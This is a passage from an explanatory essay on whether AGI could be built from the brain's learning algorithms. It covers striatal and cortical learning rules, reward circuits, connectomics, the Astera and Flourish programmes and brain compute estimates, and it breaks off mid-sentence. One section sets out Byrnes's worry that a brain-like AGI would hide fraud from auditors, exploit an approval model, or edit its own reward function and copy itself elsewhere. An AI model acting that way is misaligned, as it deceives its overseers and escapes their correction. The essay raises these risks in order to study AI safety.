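Researchers at Dartmouth, MIT and Stony Brook have tried to put such pieces together in a simulation, described in MIT News' *Biology-based brain model matches animal learning, enables new discovery*. They built it from what biologists know about how neurons connect and signal, without training it on any animal data. It has a cortex, a striatum, a brainstem and a group of cells that release bursts of the chemical acetylcholine. These bursts add noise, so at first the model responds to the same picture in different ways. As it learns which responses work, the cortex and striatum strengthen connections that quiet these cells, and the model's choices become more consistent.

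The team had the model sort patterns of dots into two categories, a task that macaques had already done. It learned about as well as the monkeys, and its progress was similarly erratic. As it learned, rhythms in its cortex and striatum became more synchronised, as they had in the monkeys.

Activity in about 20% of the model's neurons tended to predict a mistake, according to Technology Networks' *Computational Model of the Brain Matches Animals in Learning*. The team took this for a quirk of the simulation until they found similar neurons in their old monkey recordings. *Biomimetic model of corticostriatal micro-assemblies discovers a neural code* (2026) calls these incongruent neurons. Earl Miller, one of the researchers, suggests that they keep an animal trying alternatives in case the rules change.

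A model that predicts something new about real brains deserves more credit than one that only fits old data. But the researchers revised their designs to meet known constraints, such as how neurons synchronise with rhythms, so they built in some of the model's resemblance to real brains. The model's task, sorting dots into two categories, is also easy for ordinary software. Several of the researchers have founded a company to develop the model and want to use it to test treatments for brain disorders.

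### An algorithm that came from computer science

Sutton published the standard account of temporal-difference learning in 1988, and a few years later Gerald Tesauro at IBM used it to build a backgammon program that played nearly as well as the best humans. Both came before the 1997 paper on dopamine. In 2017 DeepMind researchers likewise introduced the idea of predicting the spread of rewards because it improved their game-playing programs, and Dabney's group then looked for it in mice. In both cases neuroscientists recognised the algorithm in the brain because AI researchers had already described it.

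The striatum supports Byrnes's second premise, because its main rule seems to fit in two lines. But it counts against the expectation that AGI will follow soon after neuroscientists decode a learning algorithm. Researchers have had this algorithm for almost forty years and have known about its match with dopamine for almost thirty. DeepMind's Atari system used it to learn many games, but had to learn each one separately.

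The juice example shows what is missing, because the programmer had to specify the states, and those were as simple as "light" and "pause". For the founder, a state would be something like "the bank is nervous and our best engineer may leave", and she needs a rich model of the world to know that she is in it. In Byrnes's theory the cortex provides this model, so he can say that decoding the striatum alone was never going to be enough. That is a fair answer, but once the cortex's learning rule is known, someone could also say that decoding the cortex alone was never going to be enough.

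AI developers don't always use the algorithm, even though they have it. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind neuroscientist who now runs Convergent Research, told Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that it was "kind of crazy" that reinforcement learning works for LLMs without value functions (*Adam Marblestone*, 2025). When an LLM solves a maths problem, the usual training makes every step of its answer more likely, including the useless ones.

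### Where the reward comes from

The programmer also had to decide that juice was worth 1. In an animal, Byrnes thinks, innate reward circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem set the values of rewards. Evolution selects for surviving offspring, but a reward for that would come far too late to teach a young animal anything. Marblestone, who also wrote the Asterisk essay, says that evolution built up a set of intermediate rewards instead. Food and warmth are obvious ones. Others encourage play, exploration and attention to faces, which help the animal only later. A beaver may find it rewarding to pick up sticks, which could explain why it learns different things from a squirrel even though their cortexes are built in much the same way.

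These circuits also get their own sensory input. The superior colliculus, part of the brainstem, gets signals directly from the eyes and can detect threats, and probably faces, without learning what they look like.

But people care about many things that no innate detector could recognise. Marblestone's example is the shame of saying something stupid in front of a scientist he admires. The genome can't contain a description of that scientist, or of science. The cortex learns these concepts during life and stores them in neurons that nobody could have identified in advance, so it is not obvious how an innate circuit could connect to those neurons.

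Byrnes's answer is that other parts of the brain learn to predict what the innate circuits are about to do. He calls these predictors Thought Assessors and expects to find most of them in and around the striatum. Suppose a small dark thing runs towards a girl in a garden and she flinches. The flinch is innate. A predictor with inputs from the cortex then tries to work out whether it could have seen the flinch coming:

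$$p = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad \Delta w_i = \eta\,(f - p)\,x_i.$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if concept $i$ is on her mind and 0 if not, $p$ is the prediction, and $f$ is 1 if she flinches and 0 if not. With a step size of 0.5 and weights that start at 0, "spider" and "garden" both get a weight of 0.5. On her next three visits to the garden she sees no spiders and doesn't flinch, so the weight of "garden" falls to 0.25, 0.125 and then about 0.06, while "spider" stays at 0.5. If someone now tells her there is a spider on her back, the word brings up the concept, which activates the predictor, which sends its prediction of a flinch to the innate circuit. The genome has specified only what a flinch is and that something should learn to predict it.

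Hearing about spiders that never appear should gradually weaken the connection, so the theory needs something to maintain it. In Byrnes's version, the innate circuits sometimes accept the prediction and act on it, which counts as confirmation. He thinks a brain might have hundreds or thousands of such predictors, for laughing, crying, tasting salt and so on.

Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre called the mushroom body, so the fly seems to train many predictors separately. In songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how well a note matches the song the bird learned from its tutor, so the brain must use a learned memory to calculate the reward. The same circuits suppress these signals when the bird sings to a mate instead of practising.

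In 2012, Shimon Ullman and colleagues showed that a program built to detect when one object sets another in motion could use that simple cue to learn to recognise hands from video. It could then use hands to learn where people were looking, because people tend to look at what they are handling.

Marblestone also cites a catalogue of cells across the mouse brain, in which a disproportionate share of the cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. He explains that a circuit that has to work without learning needs cells with distinctive molecules on them so that the right ones connect, while a learning circuit can repeat a few types many times. This fits the theory, but these regions also control hormones, body temperature and breathing, which would need specialised cells even if the theory were wrong. Marblestone says the details of the theory are far from proven, and he expects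 testing it would require new large-scale brain-mapping projects.

### Whether rewards matter as much as the learning rule

AI developers usually train a network on one simple objective, such as predicting the next word. Marblestone told Patel he suspects that evolution built something more like a long program, which gives different parts of the brain different things to learn at different ages. This would help explain how a small genome produces a fast learner, because a reward function might take one line of code, and even a thousand of them would need very little space.

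He also suspects that the cortex of early primates could already do most of what ours does, and that new social instincts made a much bigger cortex worthwhile. If so, humans differ from chimpanzees partly in what they find rewarding, and the drive to copy skilled adults could be one such difference.

A builder would then need to discover these rewards as well as the cortex's learning rule. But LLMs give reason to doubt this, since developers got a great deal out of next-word prediction, a very simple objective. Patel suggested in the interview that the problem might instead be how networks represent what they see and hear. Marblestone answered that nobody can tell these explanations apart until they know how the brain's areas are connected and what learning rule they use.

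### What a brain-like AGI would want

Rewards matter a lot for motivation, whatever they contribute to ability. A chess program rewarded for losing will become very good at losing. Someone who had worked out the algorithms of the cortex, hippocampus and striatum would know how a brain-like AGI learns, but its aims would not be settled until somebody wrote the reward function.

Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that such a machine wouldn't pick up decent values from the people around it. In the first stage of its training, an LLM turns what it observes directly into what it does. If people tend to write a kind reply in some context, so does the model. Brains have no such mechanism. A woman who sees a man queue for ice cream learns that queuing gets you ice cream, but she joins the queue only if she wants some, or wants to fit in. Similarly, teenagers copy a skateboarder they admire and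 avoid doing what a classmate they despise does.

Most people want to fit in because of innate social drives. An AGI without those drives would learn human norms as facts about humans. It would understand kindness, but would act kindly only as long as doing so helped it get something else it wanted.

Rewarding an AGI for good behaviour can also reward it for hiding bad behaviour. Suppose an AGI runs a company and gets a penalty whenever auditors find fraud. It can avoid the penalty by being honest or by hiding the fraud well, and Byrnes expects a capable learner to discover that hiding it works. He thinks training a second network to recognise what humans approve of wouldn't solve this, because a strong enough learner will find things that the network scores highly and humans dislike. When developers train an LLM too hard against such a network, it produces harmless gibberish, but he expects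 a brain-like AGI to produce competent plans for strange ends.

Temporal-difference learning adds another problem. When the AGI considers a plan, it relies on its learned estimate $V$, because the reward function responds only after something has happened. Usually this is fine, since a bad result soon corrects the estimate. But if the AGI edits its own reward function or copies itself to another computer, the correction comes too late.

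Byrnes concludes that an AGI of this kind would by default be indifferent to whether people live or die, but he doesn't think this about the LLMs of mid-2025. To illustrate why, he imagines that a random network would write a correct proof of a hard theorem with probability $10^{-50}$, that imitating human text raises this to 0.1%, and that all later training raises it to 30%. On these invented numbers, imitation accounts for 47 of the 49.5 factors of ten in the improvement. So most of what an LLM does, including being nice, started out as something humans do. He adds that people should worry more about LLMs if trial and error becomes a larger part of their training.

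Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in the comments. He expects that anyone building a system like this would use LLMs as components, and that weaker versions would come before a full AGI. He also thinks many existing safety methods would transfer, including training on human feedback, inspecting a network's internals, and restricting what an untrusted system can do. Some probably would, since researchers can inspect a network whatever it learned from. Training on human feedback is more doubtful, because in an LLM it selects among habits learned from human text, and a brain-like AGI would have no such habits.

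One reason for more hope is that most people do care about others, at least those close to them. Something in the brain produces this, and if it is a reward function, someone could find it and write a version for machines. Marblestone, who takes this idea seriously, mentions in Asterisk that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has become more optimistic because a mother's instincts let a baby control a much more capable adult. Marblestone thinks Byrnes's framework could turn this remark into a research programme. Researchers could compare related species with different social instincts and look for the circuits responsible. But he warns that even a perfect understanding of human drives might not show how to steer a superintelligence.

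Byrnes shares much of this hope. He guesses that compassion and the urge to follow norms take the equivalent of only dozens to hundreds of lines of code, and finding those lines is one of his main research interests. He also thinks that AI developers will have an easier job than evolution did, because they can write the drives directly. He is pessimistic because nobody has the code yet. He also doesn't want to copy all of human nature, since it includes spite and a desire for status, and since human instincts normally develop in a child with a human body and a family.

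The human example is weaker evidence than it looks. People with ordinary social drives have run death camps, and hardly any of them have had the power over everyone else that a superintelligence might have. Psychopaths can learn and plan well with very little compassion, so a laboratory could find the cortex's learning rule, attach whatever reward was convenient and get a capable system. Neuroscientists have traced a circuit in the hypothalamus that makes isolated mice seek company, but they have not yet traced one for human compassion.

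## How the algorithms might be found, and who is looking

Neuroscientists have a well-tested, though disputed, learning rule for the striatum, a promising one for the hippocampus, and only rival candidates for the cortex. The cortex's rule could come from computer science, as the striatum's did, or someone could find it in brain tissue first.

### Why the algorithm should be simpler than the brain

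Byrnes expects the search to succeed because a builder needs only the algorithm and can ignore most of the biology. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, he points out that a dendrite carries signals but also acts as a spring if you tug on it, and evolution may have found a use for that somewhere. He reasons the same way about glia, though he admits he knows almost nothing about them. He expects that removing the glia would break many of the brain's computations, because evolution had these cells available and used them. But he thinks that if glia had never existed, evolution would have produced a similar-looking circuit that did the same job, so a programmer could leave them out.

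Some researchers doubt that the brain runs anything like a program. In The Transmitter's *Brains aren’t computational machines, so what are they?* (2026), the neuroscientists Luiz Pessoa and Xaq Pitkow and the philosopher Luis Favela debate whether and how brains compute. A narrower worry is that some of the learning happens inside cells, where a theory about connections would miss it. In at least one good example, from 2014, Fredrik Johansson, Germund Hesslow and colleagues trained single Purkinje cells, the output cells of the cerebellum's cortex. They stimulated a cell's input fibres at a steady rate, then gave a teaching signal after a fixed delay of a fraction of a second. The cell learned to pause its firing at about the right moment. Because the input was the same throughout, the cell itself must have timed the pause. Most theorists had assumed that a network of other neurons supplied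 the timing.

Anyone who had copied the wiring and added a standard learning rule would have left out the timer, but a programmer who knows about it can write one in a line or two. The economist Robin Hanson has similarly argued that any system that processes signals has to keep them separate from everything else in the same material, so a simulation can leave most of the material out. This is reasonable, but it helps only if the builder knows which details carry the signal. If a brain-like AI failed to learn, any of thousands of omitted details could be the cause.

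A short algorithm can also be hard to understand. Byrnes gives the example of the busy beaver problem, which asks how much a very simple computer program can write before it stops. Mathematicians posed the problem in 1962 and settled the case of programs with five states only in 2024, even though each such program fits in a table with ten entries. Byrnes uses this to argue that parts of the brain may never have a tidy explanation. He exempts the cortex, where he expects every useful trick to have a reason someone could state. But engineers have used batch normalisation, a way of rescaling the signals inside a network, since 2015, and they still argue about why it helps. They found it by trial and error, which is much harder to do with a brain.

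### What a wiring diagram can reveal

One ambitious way to study a brain is to map all its connections. Technicians cut the tissue into slices roughly 2,000 times thinner than a hair and photograph them with an electron microscope. According to *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026), some microscopes detect electrons that pass through a slice and others detect electrons that scatter off its surface. Either way, the image must distinguish neural branches that lie just above or below one another. Software then follows each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

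| Tissue | Year of the map | Size | Recordings from the same tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* | 1986 | 302 neurons, about 7,000 synapses | None |
| Brain of an adult female fruit fly | 2024 | About 139,000 neurons, 50 million synapses | None |
| A cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex | 2025 | About 200,000 cells (including glia), 520 million synapses | About 75,000 neurons |

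A connectome shows the brain at one moment, whereas learning changes the brain over time. In the digit reader, a connectome would correspond to the 1.8 million finished weights. Someone who had only the weights could study how the network classifies digits, but would have only indirect clues about the twenty lines of code that produced those weights.

Those clues can still be useful. Sometimes an axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's output, makes two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses have had the same neurons on either side, so a rule that depends only on the two neurons' activity should have made them equally strong. In 2015 Thomas Bartol, Terrence Sejnowski and colleagues measured a handful of such pairs in a rat's hippocampus. The two members of a pair differed in size by only about 8%, while synapses in general varied about 60-fold. From this they estimated that a synapse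 can take at least 26 distinguishable sizes, which means it can store

$$\log_2 26 \approx 4.7 \text{ bits}.$$

So whatever rule sets these synapses is quite precise. A map could also test theories of credit assignment, some of which require the return connections between two areas to match the forward ones. The mouse volume includes parts of several visual areas, so it might contain enough connections of both kinds to check this.

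The mouse project also recorded the neurons' activity. MIT Technology Review's *Inside the moonshot effort to finally figure out the brain* describes the method at an earlier stage. Infrared light passes through living tissue without harming it, and fluorescent proteins inside the neurons combine the energy of two infrared photons into one visible photon. Researchers film the flashes while the mouse looks at something, then kill it and map the same tissue.

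Researchers have found that neurons in the mouse's visual cortex connect more often if they respond to similar things, even after allowing for how close together they are. This is what you would expect if cells that fire together strengthen their connections. However, the finding does little to narrow the list of proposed learning rules, because most of them, including backpropagation, could produce the same pattern, and so could innate wiring.

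Wiring can even leave simple computations uncertain. Biologists have argued for over half a century about two models of how an eye detects movement, one based on a weevil and the other on a rabbit. Suppose two neighbouring light detectors, $A$ and $B$, send signals to a cell, and the signal from $A$ arrives one step late. In the weevil model, the cell multiplies the signals:

$$R(t) = A(t-1)\,B(t).$$

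It responds when a spot of light moves from $A$ to $B$, because the two signals arrive together. In the rabbit model, the late signal blocks the other one:

$$R(t) = B(t)\,[1 - A(t-1)].$$

This cell responds to a spot moving from $B$ to $A$ and ignores the opposite direction. Both models need a slow connection from $A$ and a fast one from $B$. In a real fly, several types of neuron feed each motion-detecting cell, and a wiring diagram doesn't show how slow each one is. According to *The Idea of the Brain*, a history of neuroscience that Byrnes quotes, a 2017 map of the fly's circuit didn't settle the argument, even though it indicated which synapses excite and which inhibit. Jürgen Haag and colleagues had made more progress in 2016 by stimulating neighbouring points in a fly's field of view. They found that the fly's cells use both mechanisms.

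### The fly that worked and the worm that hasn't

Connectomes are more informative when researchers also know what a circuit is for. In 2024 Janne Lappalainen, Srinivas Turaga and colleagues built a model of the fly's motion-detecting system with about 45,000 neurons of 64 types. They used the connectome to determine which types connect and by how many synapses. The connectome does not show how quickly each type responds, how active it is at rest, or how strong a single synapse is, so the model had 734 unknown numbers. The total was this small because all neurons of one type shared the same values.

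They set these numbers by training the model to detect movement in video clips, without any recordings from flies. The model's neurons then behaved much as real ones had in 26 earlier studies. For example, the model correctly predicted which cells respond to light getting brighter or dimmer, and which respond most to movement in a particular direction. Lappalainen and colleagues also found that the approach should work best when each neuron connects to few others, as in real brains.

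This is probably the best evidence that a connectome can help people recover an algorithm. But the fly's motion detection is largely innate, and the only learning was done by backpropagation on the researchers' computer. The researchers also knew in advance that the circuit detects motion. Someone could adapt the method to study learning by keeping the wiring fixed and adjusting the learning rule until the model learned as an animal does. That would be much harder in the frontal cortex, where nobody can state the task precisely enough to train a model on it.

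Newer maps cover more of the path from seeing to acting. Google's *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map* describes a pathway from light-detecting cells in the fly's eye to a neuron that helps control its movement. A model of a whole pathway like this would be easier to check, because researchers can compare its output with what the fly does.

The worm is a reason not to expect too much from wiring diagrams. Biologists published its diagram in 1986, and forty years later nobody has a simulation that reproduces everything the animal does. OpenWorm, a volunteer project, has been working on one since 2011. In 2024 a Chinese team simulated 136 of the worm's neurons along with its body. The virtual worm wriggled towards food, but that is a small part of what a worm can do.

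Part of the missing information is how strongly each synapse acts and whether it excites or inhibits. Neurons also release chemicals that reach other cells without a synapse. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues used light to switch on the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The wiring diagram predicted these responses poorly, partly because it leaves out the chemical signals.

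Byrnes can accept all this, since he expects the worm to be harder to understand than human intelligence. But if the fly's success supports his view and the worm's failure doesn't count against it, small animals are a weak test of that view. A more relevant test is whether people can work out a general learning rule from any brain.

### Watching the brain as it learns

To find such a rule, researchers need measurements from before, during and after learning. Harnett's laboratory took such measurements in its experiment on error signals in dendrites, as did Daie and colleagues in theirs on changing connections. In 2020 Aran Nayebi and colleagues tested whether recordings could identify a rule even in principle. They trained over a thousand artificial networks with four different learning rules, including feedback alignment, and gave a separate program summary statistics about how each network's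 weights or activity changed. The program could usually tell which rule had trained the network. Activity remained a useful clue even when the measurements were noisy and covered only some of the neurons, as they do in brain recordings.

This is encouraging, but the program only had to choose among four rules that its makers already knew. If the brain uses a fifth rule, the program would pick the closest of the four.

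Another approach is to start from a general formula and let the data determine its terms. In simplified form,

$$\Delta w = \theta_1\, x r + \theta_2\, w + \cdots,$$

where $w$ is a synapse's strength, $x$ is its input, $r$ is the reward, and each $\theta$ is an unknown number. Suppose a synapse falls from 0.5 to 0.45 on a trial with no input. Then $\theta_2$ must be −0.1, which means that the synapse gradually forgets. If it instead rises from 0.5 to 0.65 when input and reward are both 1, then $0.15 = \theta_1 - 0.05$, so $\theta_1$ is 0.2.

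Researchers rarely get to see synapses change this clearly, so a computer searches for the values that best predict what they can see. In 2024, Yash Mehta and colleagues applied the method to fruit flies choosing between odours that sometimes led to a reward, and the best-fitting rule included a forgetting term. But the experimenters still have to decide which quantities might matter, and if they leave $r$ out of the formula, the method can't detect that synapses depend on reward.

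Other groups fit large networks to neural recordings without aiming for a learning rule. Benjamin Cowley and colleagues showed macaques pictures and trained a network to predict how neurons in the visual cortex would respond. According to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (2026), the network beat rival models by over 30%, and the team then shrank it to about a thousandth of its size, which made it simple enough to study. The small model's units first picked out edges and colours, then combined them in different ways. One group of units responded to dots, which may help monkeys find eyes.

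The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that researchers disagree about whether large models that predict brain responses help anyone understand the brain. Cowley's result suggests that they can, at least when someone then simplifies them. But Cowley's model describes the adult monkey's visual cortex, after learning, and doesn't show how its features arose. A dot detector, for example, could have come from backpropagation, predictive coding or the genes.

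### A chip that defeated the standard methods

More data will not help if the methods of analysis are poor. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested some of neuroscience's standard methods on the MOS 6502, a fully understood microprocessor from the 1970s with 3,510 transistors. They simulated every transistor while the chip ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, so they had the complete wiring and a perfect recording of all activity.

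They removed transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study brain damage. Some removals stopped only one of the games. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needed probably does some small piece of arithmetic that the other games didn't use, but a careless analyst could have called it a Donkey Kong transistor. Other methods found rhythms that looked like brain waves, and transistors that seemed tuned to the brightness of the screen. None of the methods revealed that the chip works by fetching instructions from memory and carrying them out in turn.

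The comparison is a little unfair to neuroscience. A microprocessor has many specialised parts, while the cortex may repeat one circuit millions of times, which would give researchers many chances to study it. Jonas and Kording also ran the methods without a theory of what a processor does. An engineer who knew about adding circuits could have looked for one and found it.

Byrnes recommends that kind of search. He thinks progress comes from researchers who understand useful algorithms, neuroscience and human behaviour, and look for a way to fit the three together. Research on dopamine is the best example. But researchers who search this way can only recognise an algorithm that somebody has already thought of, and new algorithms usually come from computer science.

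### Whether AI researchers could find it first

If a compact learning algorithm exists, a machine-learning researcher might find it without studying the brain. The historical record is mixed. Convolutional networks grew out of David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's recordings from the visual cortex of cats, on which Kunihiko Fukushima based a network design. Temporal-difference learning, by contrast, was a working algorithm before anyone connected it with dopamine.

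The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* argues that computers can easily do things that neurons can't, such as the gating operations that let some older language networks control what they keep in memory. It adds that AI improves at the pace of computer hardware, while neuroscience advances slowly. A programmer can test a new learning rule in an afternoon, whereas mapping the mouse connectome took most of a decade.

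Computers can also search for learning rules. In 2025 Junhyuk Oh, David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind had many simulated agents learn to play games while a second program adjusted their learning rule. The resulting rule did better on Atari games than the best human-designed rules, and it also worked on games not used in the search. But the rule is itself a neural network, so it can't be written as a short formula, and the search needed a lot of computing power. The search was also aimed at better reinforcement learning in video games, which may be very different from what the cortex does.

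Slides on the website of the National Academies, a US scientific advisory body, suggest that the main gap is in theories of how even artificial networks learn and represent things. They recommend starting with toy models and building up, but make an exception for large models of how areas of the mouse, monkey and human brain respond, which they say could advance AI. The gap in theory is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to work out an algorithm by observing the brain, because researchers can already see every weight in an artificial network and still lack a complete theory of how it learns.

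Many prominent researchers are more hopeful. In *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zador, Richards and colleagues called for investment in basic research that combines neuroscience and AI. Their co-authors included the deep-learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, as well as Hawkins, Lillicrap and Marblestone. A citation analysis in The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026) found that the link between the fields is real and gaining momentum, but too narrow. But citations can't show whether the ideas improved any AI system.

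AI may help neuroscience before neuroscience helps AI. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026) makes roughly that prediction for the short term in its introduction to an interview with David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist who spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs. It leaves open the possibility that discoveries about the brain could still help AI in the long term.

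Software that traces neurons has already made large connectomes possible. Imaging may also become cheaper. In 2025 a team from the Institute of Science and Technology Austria and Google embedded brain tissue in a gel, swelled it about 16-fold and traced its wiring with a light microscope. The method can also label particular proteins, so it might show some chemical details that ordinary maps miss.

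AI can propose theories too. Also in 2025, Pablo Samuel Castro and colleagues had an LLM write short programs to predict how humans, rats and fruit flies choose between uncertain rewards. A computer scored each program against the real choices, and the LLM modified the best ones. The best resulting programs predicted behaviour better than models scientists had written by hand, and people could read the code. If a similar method worked on recordings from the cortex, researchers would no longer have to think of the right rule themselves.

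The difficulty would then be getting suitable data and interpreting them. Mineault (2026), in *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, reviews predictions that neuroscientists made in 2014, at the start of their field's era of big data. He thinks the effort to build tools has succeeded, sometimes by methods other than those its planners proposed. But he finds that the tools for analysing data have changed little, with one conspicuous exception. He also thinks people are very bad at predicting exponential technology, so forecasts of how long the search will take deserve little trust.

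### Astera's two programmes

The Astera Institute is funding the search through both neuroscience and AGI research. Astera (2025) announced over $600 million across a decade for a neuroscience programme under Doris Tsao, known for her work on how monkeys recognise faces. McCaleb, Astera's co-founder, promised over $1 billion across a decade for AGI research under Dileep George, or about $100 million a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend over $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, about 6,500 times that yearly amount, according to The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think*.

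Tsao's earlier work shows what a successful result might look like. In 2017 she and Le Chang described each face by 50 numbers, which covered features such as its shape and colouring. They found that a face cell's firing rate depends on a weighted sum of those numbers:

$$r = a_1 f_1 + a_2 f_2 + \cdots + a_{50} f_{50} + c.$$

Here each $f$ is one of the face's numbers, each $a$ is how strongly that number affects the cell's response, and $c$ is a constant. From recordings of about 200 cells, the researchers could reconstruct a close likeness of the face a monkey was looking at.

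Astera hypothesizes that the brain builds its whole picture of the world by combining basic units according to rules, somewhat as a language combines words. The team will first record neurons while animals see and do many different things. Then it will write patterns of activity into the brain and check whether they change what the brain represents in the way the theory predicts. This is a good test because artificially creating a pattern that merely accompanies a perception shouldn't produce that perception. Astera's *Understanding and engineering consciousness* adds plans to study how the brain tracks objects and separates what a thing is from where it is. It also describes an atlas of brain regions, and tools that could eventually read and write single neurons in people.

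However, most of this concerns the learned model. The 50-number description of faces does not explain how a monkey's cortex learned to represent them that way. In 2021 Irina Higgins, Tsao and colleagues found that an artificial network trained on pictures of faces developed single units that closely matched single face cells. The network learned by backpropagation, so finding a similar code in the cortex doesn't show whether the cortex learns differently. Tsao's programme could succeed completely without revealing the learning rule, although any proposed rule would then have to produce the code she had found.

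The work of George's group is closer to Byrnes's question. McCaleb lists its research problems as adapting continuously to a changing world, working out which actions earned a rare reward, and organising memory so that an agent can find and reuse what it needs. Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla, who came with George from Google DeepMind, will lead work on models of the world that represent things at several levels of detail. A system using such a model might plan a trip to Paris in outline before planning details such as finding a passport.

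Astera's announcements describe plans, and the main evidence that they will work is what Tsao and George did before joining. At his company Vicarious, George built a program that could read the distorted letters in CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, after seeing relatively few examples. His work showed that ideas from the brain can reduce the data needed for a narrow problem. Ordinary networks have since become very good at reading distorted text too, by using more data.

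Astera intends to share its findings openly. This is awkward for Byrnes, who works there and hopes that nobody decodes the cortex's algorithm before there is a safety plan. He has nonetheless argued for connectomics, partly because maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem could help people find the source of human social instincts.

### Flourish

Flourish has a more commercial aim. Thomas Reardon, who led the early development of Internet Explorer and later took a doctorate in neuroscience, founded it in 2025 with Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive. Wired reported that the company raised $500 million at a $2.5 billion valuation, with about a fifth of the money coming from Jeff Bezos, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026).

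The company wants AI that uses far less energy. It says a server graphics card uses about 30 times as much power as a brain, which would be 600 watts compared with 20. It hopes to cut the card's power use more than tenfold, which would bring it below 60 watts. The Next Web puts the gap at a factor of thousands, but only because it includes the power used to train a large model.

Flourish plans to study brains in its own laboratory, which will have electron microscopes and will focus partly on cortical columns. Its goal is to find the fundamental algorithm of thought, according to *Flourish, une startup soutenue par Jeff Bezos, lève 500 millions de dollars* on the French site Developpez.com. The company would turn what it learns into software. The Next Web mentions two features of the brain that Flourish might copy. Most neurons have no direct connection to most others, and a neuron fires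 only when its input crosses a threshold, whereas many AI systems do arithmetic for every unit at every step.

Both features could save a lot of energy without bringing anyone closer to AGI. Engineers already build networks in which most units are idle at any moment, and they train them with backpropagation. Byrnes also thinks efficiency is not the main obstacle, since electricity is cheap compared with human labour. Flourish's interest in continual learning is more relevant to his view. According to SiliconANGLE, the company plans to offer a model for consumer devices that keeps learning as people use it, and is talking to a chipmaker about a processor to run the model. It is also developing a memory system that should reduce the data needed for training. The company plans to release these products well before the scientific breakthrough, which it reportedly expects within five years.

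The Next Web points out that the company had shown no working model, benchmark or product to justify its $2.5 billion valuation. Investors were betting largely on Reardon, who had already sold Meta a company that reads nerve signals at the wrist. Electron microscopes will give the company very detailed pictures of columns, but the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex already mapped contains the wiring of many columns, and nobody has yet found the learning algorithm in it.

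## How much computing power it would take

Anyone who has the learning rule still needs a computer that can run it. Byrnes's fourth premise is that the computers people already own are good enough. Nobody can test this without the learning rule, so estimates of the computing power needed start from the brain, the only thing known to run it.

### Counting operations in a brain

The usual starting point is a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, written for the foundation Open Philanthropy. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) he consulted more than 30 experts. His main method counts the signals that neurons send one another. When a neuron fires, a spike travels along its axon and arrives at each of its synapses, and a computer has to do some arithmetic for every arrival:

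$$\text{FLOP/s} = \text{synapses} \times \text{spikes per second} \times \text{FLOP per spike at a synapse}.$$

Carlsmith estimates that the brain has $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses, that neurons fire 0.1 to 1 times per second on average, and that each spike at a synapse takes 1 to 100 operations to compute. Multiplying the low values gives $10^{13}$ FLOP/s, and multiplying the high values gives $10^{17}$. The number of operations per spike accounts for a factor of 100 in that range, and the other two estimates account for a factor of 10 each.

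The third factor, 100 operations, is a guess about what a synapse does. One operation is enough if a spike just adds the synapse's weight to a running total, much as in the digit reader. The other 99 allow for the possibility that the spike's exact timing matters, or that the synapse interacts with its neighbours on the same branch.

Determining whether each neuron fires also takes computing power. In a shorter companion piece, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith allows between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron for this. With $10^{11}$ neurons, that again gives $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP/s. He thinks learning plausibly fits in the same range. He also expects glia and chemicals that drift between cells to add little, because they are mostly slower or less precise than spikes.

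Overall, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ FLOP/s is enough, and puts the chance that a computer would need more than $10^{21}$ FLOP/s at under 10%. The higher number comes from the brain's energy supply. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit, and at body temperature the brain's 20 watts is enough for at most about $7 \times 10^{21}$ erasures per second. If each operation erases several bits, the brain can't be doing much more than $10^{21}$ operations per second.

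Other methods give very different answers. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina does about $10^9$ calculations per second, assuming that it detects edges and motion. The retina does more than that, and neural networks that predict its output better might need $10^{13}$ to $10^{14}$ FLOP/s. The whole brain is a thousand to a million times as large as the retina, depending on whether you compare weight, neurons or something else. Scaling up Moravec's figure therefore gives $10^{12}$ to $10^{15}$ calculations per second for the brain, and scaling up the figure for the networks gives $10^{16}$ to $10^{20}$ FLOP/s. But the networks may use more computation than the retina's job requires, so Carlsmith treats them as weak evidence.

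All of these numbers are estimates of how much computing power would be enough, not of the minimum needed. Carlsmith compares the problem to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs by studying an old bridge, when a better design might use half as many. He also warns that his sample of experts may lean towards low estimates.

### The cost of a simulated childhood

$10^{15}$ FLOP/s would run an adult mind, but a builder has to raise one first. Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague, estimated what that might take in a 2020 draft report on when AI could transform the world. One of her estimates, the lifetime anchor, starts from the computation a brain does while it grows up. Thirty years is about $10^9$ seconds, so

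$$10^{15} \text{ FLOP/s} \times 10^{9} \text{ s} = 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}.$$

Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, has a peak speed of about $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, and large training runs might get 40% of that. At $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful FLOP/s, a childhood takes

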